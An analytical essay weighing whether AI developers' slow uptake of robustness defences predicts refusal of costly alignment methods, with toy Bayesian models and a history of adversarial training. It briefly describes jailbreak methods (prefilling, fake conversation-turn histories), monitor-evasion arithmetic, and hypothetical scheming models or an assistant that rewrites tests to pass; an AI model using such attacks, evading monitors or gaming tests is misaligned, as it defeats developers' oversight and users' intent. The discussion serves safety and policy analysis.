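# Does slow adoption of robustness methods predict that AI developers will refuse costly alignment methods?

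## The argument that small refusals predict large ones

AI developers, the companies that train and release large AI models, decide which safety methods go into their products. Some methods are easy to adopt, while others slow a model down, make it less useful or take months of engineering. Nobody yet knows how great these burdens would be for methods that keep a much more capable system reliably doing what people want. Until we know, the obvious evidence about whether developers would accept them is how developers have responded to smaller ones. Some people in AI safety see that record as a bad sign. They reason that companies unwilling to accept modest burdens to protect their models against misuse are unlikely to accept large ones to protect people from the models themselves.

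The smaller refusals in this argument concern methods for improving robustness, which is how well a model or its safeguards keep working when someone deliberately tries to make them fail. An email spam filter, for example, may catch nearly every advertisement for cheap pills but miss one that spells "pills" with a numeral or hides the word in a picture. Such a filter is accurate but not robust. The usual attack on a chatbot is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to make it fail.

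An AI system can be very good at a task without being robust. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI, describes an attack on KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games by exploiting weaknesses in KataGo's play.

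Alignment is a different property. An aligned system pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant to fix some code so that it passes its tests, and the assistant rewrites the tests instead. No attacker is involved, but the assistant has satisfied the literal request in a way the programmer did not want.

People in the field call the burden of preventing this sort of thing the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra money, developer time and computing power that an aligned system needs compared with an unaligned one, plus the performance it loses. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to release an unaligned system. If alignment destroyed all of a system's usefulness, developers could choose only between an unaligned system and none. Most people expect something in between. According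 to the EA Forum entry on the subject, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano separates two ways of dealing with the tax, which are getting developers to pay it and reducing it. Pessimism about developers' record concerns the first.

Earlier work has already compared robustness with alignment. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea of a safety tax back to adversarial training of image classifiers, which made them more robust but less accurate. The FAR.AI essay uses the term "robustness tax" by analogy with the alignment tax. With both robustness and alignment, a developer gives up some ordinary performance for better behaviour in situations that ordinary tests rarely cover.

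### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the pessimistic argument runs:

1. Methods for making AI models more robust existed.
2. They cost developers little.
3. Developers did not adopt them.
4. Therefore developers' willingness to pay for safety is low.
5. Methods that would align very capable systems may cost far more.
6. Therefore developers will refuse those methods too.

This numbered version of the argument is a reconstruction. People have asserted its parts separately, usually in conversation or online comments, and often with some other request to developers in mind.

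Three of the terms need defining. "Adopt" here means to use a method in models that developers release, so publishing a paper on a defence does not count as adopting it. "Willingness to pay" means the largest cost a developer would accept for a given gain in safety. A refusal therefore puts a ceiling on willingness to pay only if the developer expected the method to improve safety. "Cost" includes integration cost, which is the staff time and the risk of side effects that come with fitting a new method into an existing process for training and serving models. A defence that adds 1% to the computing bill can still be expensive if engineers must take apart a system that works.

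*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) treats ease of integration as a main influence on whether developers adopt a safety method. It advises inventors of safety methods to build on the training process developers already have, since developers are more likely to use a method that is simple to implement and does little harm to a model's general capabilities. The paper's own proposal, adding synthetic documents to the data a model first learns from, needs no new algorithm or architecture. The advice is sensible whether or not the pessimists are right, though it assumes that effort and lost capability affect which methods developers adopt.

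### Who holds something close to it

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, gave a careful version of the claim about low willingness to pay in The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*, a podcast episode of September 2025. The host, Nathan Labenz, had asked what developers would do on discovering that their next models were scheming against them, and suspected that they would edit the model's standing instructions, add another filter and carry on. Gleave agreed that there did not currently seem to be "enough will to take really significant capabilities or performance hits" for the sake of safety and reliability. (The published transcript swaps the speakers' labels from about the 51st minute, so the answer stands under Labenz's name, but the speaker goes on to describe FAR.AI's experiments as his own team's.)

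Gleave expected developers to differ. Some might accept a loss of performance because large companies and safety-critical industries would rather buy a reliable model. Others would put capability and speed above all else, and adopt safety measures only when they required little sacrifice or made the product more useful. He criticised the existing defences partly because developers had started on them late. Developers could see from the trend that their models would soon reach dangerous levels of capability, but did little work on filters until a model was about to reach them.

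Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, a group working on how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, wrote that AI safety researchers spend far too much effort on scenarios in which there is enough political will to use seriously costly and inconvenient techniques. He offered two explanations. Employees of AI companies have reason not to say how little delay their employers would tolerate, because an accurate answer would make the company sound reckless. Safety advocates outside the companies dislike discussing a future in which developers adopt only cheap measures, because they fear making it seem acceptable, and some hope that asking for a lot will make companies more willing to grant a smaller request. As a result, he thinks, researchers work too much on plans that would give high assurance of safety and too little on what a reluctant company might actually do.

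Shlegeris has also said that some forty measures, none of which look very hard, would probably remove much of the danger from misaligned AI, and that he has sharply lowered his estimate of how many of them companies have the time or appetite for. This comes closest to the inference from small refusals to large ones, since the measures he has in mind are supposed to be easy. "Limited political will" in this sense need not mean none: Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* includes the case of a developer that gives way to safety-minded people up to some threshold of cost. (Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt has tried to estimate how far the risk of an AI takeover depends on such will.)

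The inference from small refusals to large ones appeared earlier in debates about whether companies might slow AI development. The argument was that a company unwilling to spend a tiny part of its profits on reducing risk would hardly want to give up those profits altogether. The practical conclusion was to ask companies for less, such as access to models for outside safety tests.

*Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* is an essay about ways to stop people from using AI for serious crimes. In an online discussion of it, from the days of GPT-4 and Claude 2, its author estimated the cost of a safeguard that developers might refuse, having a human read every message sent to ChatGPT. A subscriber who sends ten messages a day sends about 300 a month. Reading them at 15 seconds each takes an hour and a quarter, which costs $6.25 at a wage of $5 an hour and $18.75 at $15,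 out of a subscription of $20. The author thought that a safety-minded company such as Anthropic might pay this and that many others would be "reluctant or unable" to. Automated monitors could cut the cost by 90% or 99%, but only if attackers could not easily fool them. On this estimate, robustness is partly a way to make other safeguards affordable, so a developer that neglects it raises the cost of safeguards it may need later.

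### The replies

One reply is that the robustness methods did not work. FAR.AI's 2023 essay divided the known defences into those researchers had broken and those nobody had yet made a concerted effort to break. If so, a developer's refusal to adopt them does not show whether it would refuse a costly alignment method that worked.

Others answer that safeguards do spread once they are proven, required by law or watched by the public. In the 2025 essay *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, points to seat belts and flame-retardant children's pajamas. Both were worth having for society as a whole, but private companies had too little incentive to supply them unprompted. If that is the right comparison, refusals are evidence about developers' incentives, which governments can change.

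The most optimistic reply is that industry adopts good technical ideas without pressure. A commenter on Green-Lowe's essay argued that shares are worthless if the shareholders are extinct, so the leading companies will use a solution to alignment if one exists and the alignment tax is not too high. Green-Lowe argues for advocacy because companies have bad incentives, but agreed that they would adopt most good technical safety ideas soon after their invention.

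That last reply depends on its condition about the tax. Developers might adopt every effective idea that carries a small tax within months and still refuse one that carries a large tax. Rapid adoption of low-tax defences would therefore support the optimists' account of the past and remove the pessimists' evidence, but it wouldn't show that the pessimists' prediction is false.

"It did not work" is a weaker excuse for a refusal in 2026 than for one in 2023. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still calls adversarial training a standard but flawed defence, and cites a competition that found more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. But it also reports that developers' efforts have made attacks much more work. Gleave said in 2025 that his team had often broken the newest defences because developers had made mistakes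 in building them, not because the underlying method was unsound. He had spent much of a decade in the field arguing that attackers had the advantage. By mid-2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he thought that defenders could win where the aim is to stop a chatbot from giving detailed help with a harmful project over a long conversation.

The claim that developers did not adopt robustness methods is also too broad. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers use adversarial training on almost all state-of-the-art models, although attackers still succeed at a high rate and progress against the worst cases has been slow. Developers have not refused robustness work as such, so the pessimist has to point to particular methods they refused, or to half-hearted use of the common ones.

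Some of the methods also made classifiers noticeably less accurate. In 2022 DensePure, the image classifier with the best mathematically guaranteed resistance to small alterations, scored 84% on ordinary pictures. According to the FAR.AI essay, classifiers without such protection had reached that level four years earlier. Another defence, DiffPure, lowered accuracy on a set of celebrity photographs from 99.43% to 94%, which means about ten times as many errors. Figures from image classifiers cannot settle how large a defence's drawbacks would be for language models, but they are a reason to check each claim of "modest cost".

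The expectation that alignment will cost far more is a forecast with little evidence for or against it. The survey of reasoning models describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on two sets of safety examples, and the set that made the model safer also reduced its general abilities more. A heavy loss of that kind across everything a model does would let a less scrupulous competitor undercut a developer who accepted it. The essay *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* argues that the burden need not fall on everything. Suppose that one action in a thousand carries catastrophic risk and that handling it safely costs a hundred times the normal amount. A thousand actions then cost 1,099 units instead of 1,000, a tax of about 10%. The tax stays this low only if someone can identify the dangerous actions beforehand or confine them to a few guarded places. Companies already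 do something similar when they give only a few trusted employees access to the bank account.

### What to ask of each case

Seven bodies of evidence are relevant to the dispute. Four concern particular defences. The first is adversarial training. The second is circuit breakers, which interrupt a model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. The third is tamper resistance and filtered training data, which make safeguards harder to remove from open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify). The fourth is constitutional classifiers, Anthropic's separate models for blocking harmful inputs and outputs. The other three bodies of evidence are the uneven safeguards of four developers who had similar methods available, the measures that companies took under legal or public pressure, and what developers have spent on alignment itself.

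The same four questions apply to each of the seven safeguards: how much it cost, including integration; how well it worked against people trying to defeat it; which developers put it into released models; and why developers did or didn't use it. The last is usually the hardest to answer, because a company has little reason to publish why it chose not to use a safeguard.

Developers' failure to adopt a cheap, effective defence would be good evidence for the pessimists if the reason was that safety ranked low among their priorities. Failure to adopt a cheap but useless one is almost no evidence. If a developer voluntarily adopted an expensive safeguard, that is evidence against the pessimists, and it is stronger the less the developer stood to gain commercially. The commercial benefit is particularly relevant to misuse. As a participant in the exchange about monitoring costs pointed out, serious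 harm from misuse threatens an AI company's own commercial success, so spending to prevent it may be ordinary self-protection.

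## What a refusal to adopt a safeguard reveals about a developer

A developer that turns down a safeguard may care little about safety. It may also have tested the safeguard and found it useless, or have no engineers free to install it. A simple rule helps to keep these possibilities apart. Suppose that a developer adopts a safeguard when

B + P > R + I.

B is the benefit the developer expects from the safeguard. P is the pressure to adopt it from outside the small group that makes the decision, such as a regulator's fine, a large customer's threat to leave or the resignation of engineers the company needs. R is the running cost, such as extra computing, slower answers and lost sales, and I is the integration cost. All four are in the same units, say dollars.

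B depends on how much harm the developer expects without the safeguard, what fraction of that harm the safeguard would prevent, and how much the developer cares about that harm. It may care for selfish reasons. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined the incentives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to do safety research, including reputation, regulation and whether the research also makes the product more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique. It also made models more helpful to users, so even a developer that cared nothing for safety had reason to adopt it.

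### Four explanations of a refusal

An outsider can infer from a refusal alone only that B + P did not exceed R + I. The developer may give safety little weight (low willingness to pay) or believe that the method is weak. Integration may cost too much. Or the stakes may be low because the developer's current models could do little damage even after a jailbreak.

A developer that rejects a safeguard because it will sacrifice little for safety would have the same reason to reject demanding alignment methods. A developer that rejects one because it is hard to integrate might also reject those methods, if aligning a very capable model meant rebuilding the training process. The other two explanations are much weaker evidence that developers will refuse. For example, a developer whose models are still fairly harmless has not yet had to decide what it would sacrifice to align a dangerous one.

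A small dispute over Anthropic's products shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell why a developer refuses a safeguard. In a LessWrong thread, *evhub's shortform*, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team asked what Anthropic should do differently. Ted Sanders of OpenAI suggested disabling prefilling, a feature that lets customers write the first words of an answer for the model to continue. An attacker can use it to start the answer as if the model had already agreed to a harmful request. OpenAI had disabled the feature even though customers loved the control it gave them.

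Another participant tried a related trick on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, giving it a long invented history of earlier exchanges. The model declined only 1.5% of a set of questions about hazardous biology when the history used the format that marks genuine conversation turns, but declined all of them when the history was ordinary text.

Anthropic had not adopted an easy remedy for a known weakness, although a competitor already had. Someone later replied on the company's behalf that they could now give one reason, which was that Anthropic thought its constitutional classifiers would withstand prefilling. A critic answered that the public trial of the classifiers seemed to allow only one invented turn, whereas real attackers typically use hundreds. An outsider could easily have recorded the episode as a refusal to make a small effort, when the company was working on a substitute that required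 more resources.

Substitutes matter because B is only what a safeguard adds to the ones a developer already has. In January 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, with contributions from Shlegeris, worked through an example in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. Suppose a would-be bioterrorist needs 100 answers from a model. An automated monitor refers one innocent query in a thousand to a human checker and has only a 5% chance of catching each harmful query. The chance that all 100 get past it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the developer catches this person about 99.4% of the time. With a monitor like that, plus identity checks and bans, a developer would gain much less from making the model itself hard to jailbreak.

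The calculation assumes that each query carries a separate chance of detection. An attacker who finds a reliable way past the monitor can reuse it, which makes the 99.4% figure much lower. Greenblatt also acknowledged that with more than 200 people trying, one might get lucky, and that these measures don't help with open-weight models. He looked for substitutes for robustness because the field had made only slow progress on it in ten years. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the essay, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, agreed that models were hard to make "meaningfully robust" and favoured several layers of filters and checks.

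### One refusal and five refusals

How much a refusal reveals about a developer depends heavily on whether the method worked, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an outsider starts with a prior probability of 0.5 that a developer is unwilling to make sacrifices for safety. An unwilling developer rejects 95% of methods, whether or not they work, and adopts the other 5% by luck or for show. A willing developer rejects every method that fails, but also rejects 20% of methods that work, because integration is too hard or the stakes are still low.

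Take a method with a 90% chance of working. A willing developer passes over it with a probability of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a developer who passed over it is unwilling is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.28) ≈ 0.77.

If the method had only a 20% chance of working, a willing developer would pass over it with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. The same formula then gives 0.53, so the outsider learns almost nothing from the refusal.

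Several refusals can be much stronger evidence than one. Each refusal of a promising method multiplies the odds that the developer is unwilling by 0.95/0.28, or about 3.4. Five independent refusals multiply the odds by about 450, which raises the probability of unwillingness to 0.998. Each refusal of an unpromising method multiplies the odds by only 1.13, so five raise the probability to 0.65.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the five methods all rely on the same idea, so that a single kind of attack defeats all of them or none, a willing developer passes over all five with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵, or about 0.10, and an unwilling one with a probability of 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. The probability that the developer is unwilling is then 0.89.

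| Probability that the developer is unwilling | Methods with a 90% chance of working | Methods with a 20% chance of working |
|---|---|---|
| Before any refusal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one refusal | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| After five independent refusals | 0.998 | 0.65 |
| After five refusals of methods that all work or all fail | 0.89 | 0.49 |

The last figure is below 0.5 because an unwilling developer has five small chances of adopting a method by luck, while a willing developer adopts none if all five are useless.

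Several refusals can have the same cause. If a manager forbids changes to a model in the month before its launch, and that rules out five safeguards, an outsider should count the five refusals as one decision. Similarly, if four companies drop a defence after reading the same paper on how to break it, their decisions are not four independent pieces of evidence.

With the same numbers, one adoption is stronger evidence than one refusal. A willing developer adopts the promising method with probability 0.72 and an unwilling one with probability 0.05, so a single adoption lowers the probability that the developer is unwilling from 0.5 to about 0.06. But it doesn't show that the developer would adopt a costlier method.

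For real methods, the chance of success is disputed. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) describes problems at each stage of testing that add noise and bias and make papers on attacks and defences hard to compare. So the success rate reported in a defence's own paper is a poor guide to how well a developer's engineers would have expected it to work.

Expert opinion can also reverse. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, gave an example in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in December 2025. Two or three years earlier, people in the field had liked the idea of adding alignment research to models' training data so that models would be better at helping with it. Shah thought opinion was now closer to the opposite. Such text might teach a model to act like a malicious AI, and might tell a misaligned one which precautions to evade.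 A developer that ignored the original advice would have looked careless at the time, even though the same decision would now look prudent.

### From a small cost to a large one

If an outsider does establish that a developer refused a working safeguard that would have used only 1% of its computing budget, the outsider can infer that the developer would also refuse one that used 20% for the same benefit. The refusal doesn't show whether the developer would reject a safeguard with a different benefit.

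A hypothetical developer spends $10 billion a year on computing and is considering two safeguards. The first would stop fraudsters from using its chatbot to write convincing letters to strangers. It would cost 1% of the computing budget, or $100 million, and save the developer perhaps $30 million in lawsuits and bad publicity. The second would stop its coding agent from deleting customers' databases. It would cost 20%, or $2 billion, but without it the developer expects to lose contracts worth $5 billion. If both are easy to integrate and nobody outside is pressing for either, a developer with no concern for strangers would refuse the first safeguard and adopt the second.

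Governments can turn a harm to strangers into a loss for the developer. In June 2026 a US export-control order cut off access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. An Axios report quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, said one possible way to restore access was to make sure nobody could jailbreak the models, though that might be impossible. Anthropic's ability to sell the models could now depend on robustness that had mainly protected other people.

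A developer can also respond to a safeguard that needs a lot of computing by trying to reduce the amount it needs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an improved classifier that more than halved successful jailbreaks but needed 50% more computing, and then a redesign to reduce that computing.

The pessimists have a good answer to the example of the two safeguards. Alignment only partly protects the developer's own product, and much of the harm from a badly misaligned system would fall on people who never bought it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion. The expected loss to the world is $100 billion a year. A developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion a year. If it counts only that loss,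 it will refuse a $2 billion safeguard that would spare the world an expected loss fifty times as large.

Customers may not pressure developers to adopt a safeguard either. A misaligned model that was waiting for an opportunity to misbehave would work well in everyday use, so customers would have few failures to complain about. Greenblatt agreed when someone raised this point online, but thought it incomplete. If researchers had repeatedly caught models carrying out well-planned schemes in the laboratory, he thought, customers might worry that a model would occasionally steal from them, and prefer a safer one.

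Developers have a commercial reason to fix misalignment that customers notice, such as an assistant that rewrites a programmer's tests. Their incentive to fix hidden misalignment is closer to their incentive to prevent misuse, where third parties bear much of the harm. Their record of adopting robustness methods is therefore a better guide to how they will handle hidden misalignment than to how they will handle the kind customers notice.

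### When outside pressure decides

The inference from small refusals also assumes that a developer has something like an overall limit on how much usefulness it will sacrifice for safety. In a 2026 essay for Redwood Research on the safety-usefulness tradeoff, Shlegeris explains when this assumption is reasonable and when it is not. In the simple model, the developer stays within its limit by choosing the measures that reduce risk most for each unit of usefulness lost. People who want more safety can invent measures that achieve more for the same sacrifice, or persuade the developer to sacrifice more.

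The model fits what Shlegeris calls a rushed reasonable developer. Such a company shares the safety researcher's beliefs and values but thinks it cannot slow down, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and letting it catch up would be disastrous. The model also fits some companies that care less. If valued employees can threaten to resign, management may agree to make changes of their choosing, up to a limit on the total burden to the company. The employees will choose the changes they think do the most good within that limit, and because they work there, they can see whether the company makes them.

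If a developer of either kind rejects an effective measure that requires few resources, its allowance must be close to zero or already committed to better measures. The pessimists' inference is strongest in this case.

The link between a safeguard's cost to the developer and its adoption is much weaker when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. Employees who have not thought much about AI risk may be satisfied by measures that do little to reduce it. Outside assessors have to concentrate on dangers they can demonstrate to their own audience. Legislators must choose particular measures in advance, leave out those that nobody can verify, and deal with lobbyists who want to change the text. Shlegeris thinks cost to the developer remains important under these conditions but may account for less than half of what determines whether a measure is feasible. How easy the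 demand is to understand and who happens to like it also matter.

In the adoption rule, P then varies between safeguards for reasons that have little to do with safety. A company might refuse a cheap measure that only specialists have heard of and accept an expensive one that a legislature demands. Neither decision would show how much the company would give up for alignment. This gives the optimists only limited support, because the same pressure can also lead to what Shlegeris calls "safety theater", and he expects the development of dangerous AI to involve both kinds of situation. He now places less hope in a few employees implementing cheap techniques and is more inclined to push companies towards larger sacrifices.

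### Why developers make few changes at a time

In his interview with Wiblin, Shah explained why integration can take so much work. Google DeepMind has to produce one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for its Gemini model and one system for serving it to users. Together these must meet something like a hundred requirements, such as following instructions, speaking many languages, answering quickly and behaving safely. A change meant to improve one affects the others in ways nobody anticipated. As a result, the company can make only a few safety improvements at a time, although its staff know of many more.

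Shah advises people outside the companies to think of them as apathetic rather than hostile, spell out exactly what a developer needs to do, and show why it won't damage anything else the developer cares about. He doesn't mean "apathetic" literally, and pointed out that DeepMind has paid for a safety team since before he joined, though it didn't have to.

Filters outside the model are easier to change than its weights. If Shah is right, we should expect developers to adopt external classifiers sooner than defences that alter the model, even where the classifiers cost more to run. The invented numbers above would also seem to overstate how strongly a refusal indicates unwillingness. If a willing developer passes over 60% of the methods that work, instead of 20%, one refusal of a promising method raises the probability of unwillingness to 0.60 rather than 0.77.

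This explanation is convenient for a developer's employee to give, and the effort needed to integrate a safeguard is not entirely separate from the developer's willingness to make that effort. Shah said that his team now needs people who will do the obvious thing and get it into the product more than it needs people looking for the ideal method. A company that cared more about safety could hire more people to do this integration work, or delay a launch until they had finished. Wiblin asked whether such a fragile process would make it hard to respond quickly to new safety concerns, and Shah conceded that it would to some extent. An alignment method that required new weights would meet the same obstacle.

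### When robustness competes with other safety work

If a developer can make only a few safety changes at a time, each change it makes prevents it from making another. This lends some support to the claim that developers neglected robustness because they had more important safety work to do.

One participant in the thread that began with evhub's question argued against disabling prefilling because other measures were more efficient ways to improve robustness. The participant also thought that AI companies should not generally put resistance to jailbreaks ahead of other concerns, except as practice for later problems. Still, the participant thought it fairly clear that the companies would not behave responsibly once the risk was existential, since doing so would probably mean shutting down. For that reason, the participant was unsure about demanding responsible conduct over smaller harms,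 at a cost of perhaps $30 billion a year, if the effort took away from work on the larger ones. Someone can therefore be very pessimistic about developers without basing that view on their record on jailbreaks.

In a 2024 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt similarly wrote that research on preventing misuse of models that companies serve online was less valuable for most people to work on than research on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. But he also wrote that companies should manage catastrophic misuse, and that the monitoring he proposed would carry over well to controlling misaligned models. So a developer that neglects this kind of work is not doing so to save effort for alignment.

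Developers also could not count on models becoming robust without deliberate work. In 2024 Greenblatt considered it plausible that the first dangerously powerful models would be considerably more robust by default. But *State of Jailbreaks*, a later talk from FAR.AI, used data from an attack competition to show that more capable models were only somewhat harder to break. Companies had achieved much larger gains by deliberately investing in classifiers and training techniques.

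Neglecting alignment doesn't necessarily show indifference either. Another participant in the thread thought Anthropic acted as though its models were quite unlikely to be scheming, perhaps 3%. A developer that believes 3% will spend a tenth as much on protection against scheming as one that believes 30%, even if both care equally about the outcome. Evidence that scheming is more likely could persuade the first developer to spend more, but it would have little effect on a developer that did not care.

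If developers gave robustness low priority because they were focusing on larger risks, their research should show work on those risks. The safety papers counted by Delaney and colleagues partly test this for the years before most current safeguards existed. Of 80 papers that the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024, ten were about robustness. Nineteen were about interpreting what happens inside models, which fits this explanation because it has no obvious connection with jailbreaks. The largest group, 31 papers, was about human feedback, where research on supervising very capable systems overlaps with making chatbots more useful. None were about controlling a model that might already be misaligned, although companies do not publish everything they work on.

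## Adversarial training in image classifiers and language models

Researchers developed adversarial training for image classifiers. Around 2013, they discovered that they could make a neural network mislabel a photograph, often with high confidence, by changing the photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. One response was adversarial training, which means generating such images during training and teaching the network to label them correctly.

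The standard version comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss, a number that is larger the worse the model's answers are. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that solve

min_θ E [ max_(δ ∈ S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss. The attacker adds to the picture a change δ from the set S of permitted changes. E stands for the average over all pictures. The inner part of the formula is the largest loss that a permitted change can cause on a given picture. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average of these losses as small as possible.

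Many of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range.

Nobody can calculate the exact worst change for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it. Their attack starts from a random point close to the original picture, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has gone beyond the limit. On CIFAR-10, they repeated these last two steps seven times for each picture during training. To check the approximation, they ran the attack on a few pictures from 100,000 random starting points each. It kept reaching similar losses, which suggests that much worse changes are rare or hard to find. A network with a low loss on these attacks should therefore resist most others within the limit, but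 it may still fail on changes outside it, such as rotating the picture.

### What it cost and what it bought

Mądry and colleagues' network labelled 95.2% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly after ordinary training. After adversarial training it managed 87.3%, and 45.8% when they attacked it. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, compared the same defence with ordinary training and with a cheaper version of their own:

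| Training method | Ordinary pictures correct | Attacked pictures correct | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Adversarial, seven attack steps | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |
| "Free" adversarial | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |

The seven-step version took about seven times as long as ordinary training because each step of the attack needs roughly as much computation as an update to the network. Shafahi and colleagues estimated that the methods then in use took between 3 and 30 times as long as ordinary training. Two earlier groups had needed 53 and 128 high-end processors for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

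The "free" version avoids nearly all of this by using the same pass through the network to work out both how to improve the parameters and how to make the picture more damaging. With it, four processors could train a robust ImageNet classifier in two days. But the method was "free" only relative to a slow baseline. *Fast is better than free* (2020) pointed out that it still took more than ten hours on CIFAR-10, while other researchers had cut ordinary training to minutes.

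The loss of accuracy was harder to remove. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that training against stronger attacks reduced accuracy more. When the attacker could change each colour value by up to 2, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 92.20% to 89.64%, and the network labelled 69.92% of attacked pictures correctly. With a limit of 8, accuracy was 79.57% on ordinary pictures and 41.93% on attacked ones. Mixing ordinary pictures into the training recovered some of the lost accuracy but reduced robustness by a similar amount.

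"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" also proves that the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack is sometimes unavoidable. In its example, a classifier can use one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time, and many faint clues, each barely better than guessing. By averaging the faint clues, the classifier can be right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker who shifts each of them slightly can make the average point to the wrong answer. Any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy in this example is right at most 19% of the time under attack, while one that relies on the strong clue alone is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. The proof concerns invented data, so it doesn't establish how much accuracy a robust classifier of real photographs must lose.

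Later work reduced the loss without eliminating it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests every entry with the same four attacks. Among the leading networks on CIFAR-10, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists one from 2021 that classified 66.1% of images correctly under attack and one from 2023 that classified 71.1% correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a newer network by Bartoldson and colleagues first, so the record is now above 71%. The 2023 network still mislabelled 29% of the altered images, though a person would hardly see the changes.

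Leaderboard scores are a poor guide to how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the entries also differ in size, design and training data. *VanillaBench* (2026), which examines 98 robust CIFAR-10 models published from 2018 to 2024, warns that comparing them with the best ordinary classifiers mixes the effect of adversarial training with that of design differences. Robustness can also require a larger model. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, small networks trained against a strong attack gave every picture the same label, whereas larger ones learned to classify. A company that wanted robustness might therefore have had to pay to run a larger model for as long as it offered the product.

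### Did industry refuse it?

The best-known evidence on what companies did is an interview study by Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They interviewed 28 organisations, of which 18 had more than 1,000 employees and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care and government. At each organisation, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person.

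All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems was important to their business. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure those systems against attack. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem, and only five had a working knowledge of it. One security analyst said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" and was far more worried about fraudulent emails and malware.

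These interviews don't show that organisations refused adversarial training, because they covered the security of machine learning in general, and an organisation that has barely heard of a defence hasn't refused it. Most of the 28 organisations also weren't comparable to today's AI developers. Only two built their systems from scratch. The rest used other companies' toolkits or services, and many of their security analysts assumed that the suppliers had already dealt with such attacks. The sample also left out start-ups and came mostly from the United States and Europe.

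One possible explanation for the low uptake is that companies would not pay for security. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) offers some support. It cites interviews with 72 practitioners, from which the interviewers concluded that awareness of security threats was low because companies put functionality first.

Adversarial training also protected against an attack few companies faced. When Kumar and colleagues asked 28 organisations which attack would hurt most, ten chose poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data, and six chose theft of the model. Two chose adversarial examples, the altered inputs that adversarial training is meant to defend against. (The published answers add up to 29.) *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) acknowledges that many of the situations researchers study can be criticised as "rather artificial".

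We can use the figures in the table to estimate how common or harmful attacks must be for adversarial training to be worthwhile. Suppose that a website uses an image classifier to screen uploads. Adversarial training adds 7.76 mistakes for every 100 ordinary pictures and prevents 45.84 for every 100 attacked ones. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the defence is worthwhile only if attackers supply more than about one in seven pictures. If they supply one in a thousand, a successful attack must do about 170 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake for the defence to be worthwhile.

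Even that calculation overstates the value of the defence, because it assumes that attackers stay within the limit on how much they can change each pixel. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter has no reason to do that, and can crop the picture, rotate it or upload a different one.

The second explanation therefore fits the evidence better, at least for ordinary businesses. In the adoption rule, B was small because the attack was rare and the protection partial, while R included a large increase in everyday mistakes. A company that cared a lot about security would often have made the same choice. The calculation might be different for a driverless car, where one successful attack could kill someone, but Kumar and colleagues thought the organisations they interviewed had no cars or drones to protect.

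Adversarial training, however, was one of the few defences for image classifiers that held up. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) recall in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that most others failed, often against attacks that already existed when the defences came out. A company could trust the published result for adversarial training and still have no use for the method.

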